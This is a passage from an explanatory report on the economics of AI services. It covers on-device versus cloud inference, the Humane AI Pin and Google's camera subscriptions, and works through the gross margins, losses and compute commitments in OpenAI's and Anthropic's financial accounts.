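The required subscription looks by far the best, but the calculation leaves out everyone who refuses to buy a device with a monthly fee. The free period breaks even if about 29% of owners subscribe, but if use doubles, all of them would have to subscribe. The free period also lets the maker see how people use the features before it sets a price, which was a sensible precaution for Samsung in 2024. But owners come to see the features as part of what they bought, and a competitor that keeps its own features free can make it impossible to charge the planned fee.

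### Letting the phone do the work

On-device processing runs inference on the buyer's hardware, which shifts the cost to the buyer. A data-centre chip has to serve many people at once to make tokens cheap. A phone's chip serves only its owner, which would be wasteful if the maker were renting it. But the owner has already paid for the chip and also supplies the electricity. A full phone battery holds less than a third of a cent's worth of electricity, so hardly anyone will notice the added cost.

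Memory limits which phones can run AI models. Apple's main on-device model has about 3 billion weights, which take up roughly 0.75 gigabytes when compressed to 2 bits each. The phone needs more memory for the text the model is processing and for other apps. Apple restricted its AI features to iPhones with at least 8 gigabytes of memory, which excluded the standard iPhone 15 when it was barely a year old. On-device AI can therefore require customers to buy a new phone, which is part of its appeal to phone makers.

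Small models are also less capable. Alazraki and colleagues' smallest model nearly matched the largest on tasks that took people a few seconds but did far worse on long ones. A phone can summarise a message or correct a paragraph, but it can't handle a research task that needs hundreds of steps. Apple therefore sends harder requests to its own servers, and since December 2024 users have been able to pass questions to ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported before the launch that Apple wasn't paying OpenAI for this. OpenAI bore the cost of those answers in return for access to iPhone users, some of whom might subscribe.

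Since September 2025, Apple has also let other developers use its on-device model in their apps without paying for each request. A notes app that summarises text on the phone has no inference bill however often people use it, so its developer can offer it free or for a single payment. The same app built on a cloud model needs a subscription, advertising or a limit on use.

Samsung lets owners restrict Galaxy AI to processing on the phone. The setting is meant for privacy, but each person who turns it on also reduces cloud costs and loses the features that need a larger model.

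### The AI Pin and the home camera

Humane, an American start-up, began selling its AI Pin in April 2024. The device clipped to clothing, answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's hand. It cost $699, plus a required subscription of $24 a month that included a mobile connection. It depended on Humane's servers for almost everything.

Humane's $24 monthly fee should have covered the cost of answering users' questions. Twenty short questions a day would cost about $5.40 a month at Sol's list prices, though models were more expensive in 2024 and Humane also had to pay for the mobile network. But too few people kept the device to support the company. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and according to internal figures The Verge published in August 2024, about 10,000 pins had shipped and only around 7,000 were still with customers. At $24 a month, 7,000 subscribers would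 bring in about $2 million a year, while Humane had raised more than $230 million from investors.

In February 2025 HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and Humane's AI Pins stopped working within days. Only recent buyers got refunds. Everyone else was left with a $699 device that could do little more than report its battery level. Even when a subscription covers the cost of each answer, the service can shut down if too few people subscribe. A less capable device that ran its AI locally would have kept working.

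Home cameras are a better fit for a monthly fee because people already paid one to store recordings. Google launched Home Premium in October 2025 to replace its older Nest Aware plans. The $10-a-month plan stores video and adds a conversational assistant. The $20 plan also uses Gemini to describe what the cameras saw and to search recordings, so an owner can ask who left the gate open. Google sold a new indoor camera for $100 at the same time, while five years of the $20 plan cost $1,200. The camera works without a plan but keeps only a few hours of clips.

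Google can afford to describe the recordings because the camera's own chip first detects people, animals and vehicles, so the cloud model needs to process only the relevant clips. If a camera sends 30 clips a day, each requiring 2,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, the descriptions would cost about 20 cents a month at the list prices of Luna, OpenAI's small model. If the cloud model instead processed one frame every second, at 250 tokens per frame, it would use 21.6 million input tokens a day and cost about $65 a month.

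The result still depends on the model and the number of cameras, since the plan charges the same fee for one camera or several. Ten cameras sending clips at that rate would cost about $2 a month on Luna and $40 on Sol. Google doesn't appear to publish how many households subscribe or what they cost to serve, so the plan's profit is unknown. When a customer stops paying, most of the cloud cost of serving them also stops.

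## What company accounts show

Critics often claim that AI companies lose money on every user. Company accounts allow a partial test of this claim because they separate the cost of serving customers from the much larger cost of developing new models. The result depends on what counts as serving customers, and especially on how a company accounts for free users.

### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron worked from audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified.

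| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | 3.5 times |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 2.8 times |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5 times |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2 times |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 1.7 times |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | 2.4 times |

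*Cost of revenue* is the accounting term for the direct cost of what a company sells. For OpenAI, most of it should be inference. Subtracting it from revenue gives the gross margin:

($13.07 billion − $7.50 billion) ÷ $13.07 billion = 43%

The same calculation for 2024 gives 28%. On this measure, OpenAI had an average of 43 cents left from each dollar customers paid in 2025 after the direct cost of serving them. It lost money because of its other spending. Research and development alone cost $6 billion more than the company's revenue.

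The eightfold increase in Zitron's title refers to the net loss, which rose from $5.1 billion to $38.5 billion. Net loss is a poor measure of the cost of serving users here because the 2025 loss, before OpenAI assigned part of it to other owners, included $41.55 billion from changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants. The operating loss, which excludes those changes, grew more slowly than revenue.

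### Where OpenAI counts its free users

Earlier press reports put OpenAI's 2025 gross margin at 33%, ten points lower than the audited figures imply. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, calculates that a 33% margin means about $8.8 billion in inference costs, $1.3 billion more than the audited cost of revenue. It also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference, including about $4.5 billion for paying users, which leaves roughly $4 billion for free users.

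The lower margin apparently subtracts the cost of inference for all users, while the higher one subtracts only what OpenAI classifies as cost of revenue. If the inference figures are right, OpenAI must record some of its computing costs under another heading.

Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counts the cost of computing for free users as sales and marketing, since the free service is its main form of advertising. They noticed that The Information first reported sales and marketing spending of $300 million for 2024 but later implied more than $1 billion. Computing for free users could explain the difference. The audited figure of $1.11 billion is consistent with the later report, although stock awards to sales staff could also explain part of the gap.

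The audited cost of revenue also fits this explanation. OpenAI reportedly gives Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $2.6 billion in 2025, and companies normally count such payments as a cost of revenue. Adding $4.5 billion of inference for paying users brings the sum to $7.1 billion, which leaves only $0.4 billion of the audited total for free users and everything else.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are harder to reconcile with the idea that its sales and marketing costs included $4 billion of computing for free users. Zitron lists $17.2 billion of Microsoft charges in 2025, of which $10.59 billion came under research and development, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and only $527 million under sales and marketing. Nearly $3.5 billion of the computing for free users would therefore have had to come from other suppliers. That is possible, but the published figures don't show where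 OpenAI books the cost.

For the claim about losing money on every user, it helps to calculate the margin in several ways.

| Costs subtracted from 2025 revenue | Amount | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | $7.5 billion | 43% |
| Inference for all users | $8.8 billion | 33% |
| Cost of revenue plus sales and marketing | $13.2 billion | −1% |
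| All operating costs except research and development | $14.8 billion | −13% |
| All operating costs | $34.0 billion | −160% |

The fourth row includes both cost of revenue and sales and marketing, so it doesn't depend on how OpenAI divides free users' computing between them. Customers' payments almost exactly covered the two together, leaving nothing for administration or the next model.

Free users cost OpenAI money in 2025, when ChatGPT had no advertisements. The service had 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. If an average of 500 million people used it for free in 2025, $4 billion works out to about 67 cents a month each. That is several times the 4 to 11 cents that 100 text requests would cost on Luna at October 2026 list prices. But OpenAI was using older models in 2025, and its free users also made images.

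Video can push the average up quickly. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that Sora 2, OpenAI's app for short AI videos, produced about 330 million clips in late 2025 and cost around $250 million to run. People had downloaded the app only about 9 million times, so running it cost roughly $28 per download.

The average paying customer, by contrast, paid almost three times what their inference cost. This average includes businesses and developers as well as people on a $20 plan, so particular plans, such as the first $200 one, could still have lost money.

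### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI recovered what it spent developing a model. They looked at 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5 and its update GPT-5.1 were OpenAI's main models. They counted everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including use of older models, because OpenAI doesn't publish results for each model. Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

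They estimated revenue from two reported figures. OpenAI had its first month above $1 billion in July 2025 and was earning about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. With steady growth between those points, the period brought in about $6.1 billion. For inference, they assumed that costs rose and fell with revenue:

$8.8 billion × ($6.1 billion ÷ $13.1 billion) = $4.1 billion

Another $0.2 billion covers other servers and networking. This total includes free users. The table adds the remaining costs one at a time.

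| Cost added | Amount | Total cost so far | Left from $6.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference and related equipment | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion | $1.8 billion (30%) |
| Staff who run and sell the service | $1.2 billion | $5.5 billion | $0.6 billion (10%) |
| Sales and marketing, without free users' computing | $0.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $0.1 billion (2%) |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion | $6.2 billion | −$0.1 billion (−2%) |
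| Microsoft's reported 20% share of revenue | $1.2 billion | $7.4 billion | −$1.3 billion (−21%) |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5.0 billion | $12.4 billion | −$6.3 billion (−103%) |

OpenAI therefore made a gross profit on GPT-5, roughly broke even after paying for staff, marketing and administration, and lost money once Microsoft had taken its share. Sevilla and colleagues also ran a simulation that varied the uncertain inputs. It gave a gross margin of 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%. After operating costs, but before Microsoft's share, the margin was −5%, with an interval from −30% to 10%, so OpenAI could have made either a small profit or a moderate loss at that stage.

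Staff pay is one of the weaker inputs. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40% of it went toward running the service, because about 40% of OpenAI's computing did. Most of the $1.2 billion is stock:

$6 billion of stock in 2025 × 42% awarded in the period × 40% = $1.0 billion

If the right share were 20%, staff would cost $0.6 billion and the margin before Microsoft's cut would be about 8%. At 60%, that margin would be about −11%.

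As a rough check, OpenAI's audited accounts show a margin before research and development of −13% for the whole of 2025, which is within the simulated interval. That figure probably includes Microsoft's share. But the accounts show $19.18 billion of research and development for the year, while Sevilla and colleagues put it at $15 billion. At the audited rate, four months would cost $6.4 billion, which makes the last row of the table worse.

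OpenAI would have needed about 11 months to recover $5 billion at a gross profit of $1.8 billion every four months, but GPT-5 was its main model for only four months. Competition shortened that period, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

The last row is also the hardest to interpret, because research spending can't be neatly assigned to one model. Some of the $5 billion paid for failed experiments, and some of what OpenAI learned from GPT-5 will help with later models. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued that each model earns back its own development cost, and that companies lose money only because the next model costs more. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion the next year after serving costs, while the company spends $5 billion on its successor. The company loses $3 billion that year, even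 though the model made $1 billion over its life. The GPT-5 estimate doesn't rule this out for other models, but it does show that a model has to stay competitive long enough to earn back its development cost.

### Anthropic's public filing

Anthropic's accounts are more recent and look much healthier. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned share sale, contained financial statements up to June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, which Rijo (2026) covers in detail in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The table combines Rijo's figures with Sacra's. The first-quarter expense and operating result are calculated from the totals for longer periods.

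| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.77 | −$1.3 billion |

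In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic collected less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Two quarters later, it collected more than two dollars and made an operating profit while also paying to develop its next models, so it could not have been losing money on every customer.

Sacra warns that dividing revenue by computing expense doesn't give a gross margin, because the expense covers more than answering customers' requests. If all $18.8 billion of Anthropic's computing expense had gone to serving customers, its margin after computing costs would have been 43%. The margin is higher if some of the expense went to other work. OpenAI's audited margin for 2025 was also 43%, but the two figures aren't comparable because OpenAI counts research and development separately.

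| Share of computing expense used to serve customers | Cost of serving them | Revenue left after that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $18.8 billion | 43% |
| 75% | $14.1 billion | 58% |
| 50% | $9.4 billion | 72% |
| 27% | $5.1 billion | 85% |

A true gross margin would also subtract other direct costs, such as customer support. Even so, PitchBook's estimate of 44% for the second quarter, made before the public filing, now looks low. After all computing costs, Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left that quarter. Even if none of that computing had been for training or research, Anthropic would have needed another $0.9 billion of direct costs to bring its gross margin down to 44%.

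The last row of the table matches the figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If 85% were the margin for the whole company over these nine months, only about a quarter of its computing expense could have gone toward serving customers. The figure could also cover API sales alone, for which SemiAnalysis had estimated a similar margin in July, or it could leave out free users. Each definition has different implications for subscribers, so the 85% can't be reliably compared with OpenAI's 43% or 33%, or used as the margin on a $20 plan.

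Anthropic's $567 million third-quarter loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of spending on expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, according to the amendment that Rijo quotes. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term computing was a real expense, however, which Anthropic incurred because demand exceeded its plans. If short-term capacity cost twice as much as long-term capacity, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the shortage added $2.5 billion to the quarter's costs.

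### Commitments that outlast a monthly subscription

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, three times its revenue, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. Mowshowitz points out that these charges arose because the company's shares had become more valuable, which raised the value of the notes that investors could exchange for shares. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

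The sceptics' better argument is that Anthropic's future obligations are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The October filing described seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, and Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel deals making up 70% of that value. By the November amendment, its total commitments had reached $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion was due within 12 months. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $67.8 billion, which is less than the amount due in those 12 months.

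The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. Its revenue is still growing, and Sacra estimates that it had reached an annualised $80 billion by the end of October. Part of the money will pay for equipment that lasts several years. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the next year's commitments twice. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gives a planned price of $70 to $78 a share. At the middle of that range, the sale would raise another $59 billion for the company.

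Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, while half of its computing commitments, about $447.5 billion, fall due before 2031. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months. If one or two of them switched to a competitor, Anthropic would still owe the same amount for computing.

Long contracts could lower or raise the cost of serving a subscriber. They should replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper computing, as Nolan reports Anthropic intends. But if demand is lower than expected, the company will have to spread a fixed bill over fewer answers. With 20% fewer answers, the average cost of each rises by 25%. Subscribers might not see higher prices, because a company with idle chips could make its plans more generous to win customers back. Its list prices and allowances would not show that it was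 losing money.

### OpenAI's results in 2026

OpenAI's losses kept growing in 2026, but more slowly than its revenue. It told investors that revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to demand for its newer models and business products. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Wall Street Journal, puts the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%.

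*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives the same amounts but doesn't mention that they are adjusted to exclude employee stock awards, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including those awards makes the loss $13.5 billion, or 135% of revenue. It is fairer to compare this percentage with the audited 160% for 2025, and the improvement is then smaller than with the adjusted figures.

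OpenAI's second-quarter loss of $10.1 billion was 150% of revenue, which implies revenue of about $6.7 billion and adjusted costs of $16.8 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs rose by $4.1 billion to $20.9 billion, so costs grew by about $1.24 for each extra dollar of sales. OpenAI would be losing money on the new sales if all the extra spending went to serving customers, but some of it almost certainly went to research and development, which made up more than half of the company's costs in 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published a gross margin for any quarter of 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much went to each.

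Sceptics also have reason to be careful with OpenAI's revenue. Landymore reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. In 2025, it received $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft, both investors in the company. If all of that counted as revenue, it made up 9% of the total. Without it, and with costs unchanged, the 2025 gross margin would fall from 43% to 37%, which weakens the case that OpenAI makes a profit on each customer but doesn't overturn it.

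### What the totals hide

No published figure for either company gives the margin on a consumer plan. Anthropic comes closest by splitting its revenue into $26.3 billion from metered use and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. But the subscription figure includes businesses that pay by the seat, and the computing expense is not split the same way.

The accounts don't divide computing costs by use, so the same company totals are consistent with very different results for subscriptions. If Anthropic earns a 75% margin on metered use, serving those customers cost $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves $12.2 billion of computing for subscribers, free users, training and research. Anthropic then earned a 57% margin on subscriptions if subscribers used $3 billion of that computing, but lost $2.1 billion on them if they used $9 billion.

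OpenAI's gross margin also depends on how the company classifies the $4 billion it spends on inference for free users. Moving that expense into or out of cost of revenue could change the margin by about 30 percentage points without changing how much cash the company has. A lower margin after such a move would not mean that subscribers had become more expensive to serve.

OpenAI has confidentially filed a registration statement, according to PitchBook. In a public version, OpenAI could state how it accounts for free users and would probably have to explain what it includes in cost of revenue. OpenAI would not have to report what it earns on ChatGPT Plus, because a company can combine all its subscriptions, or its whole business, in a single line.
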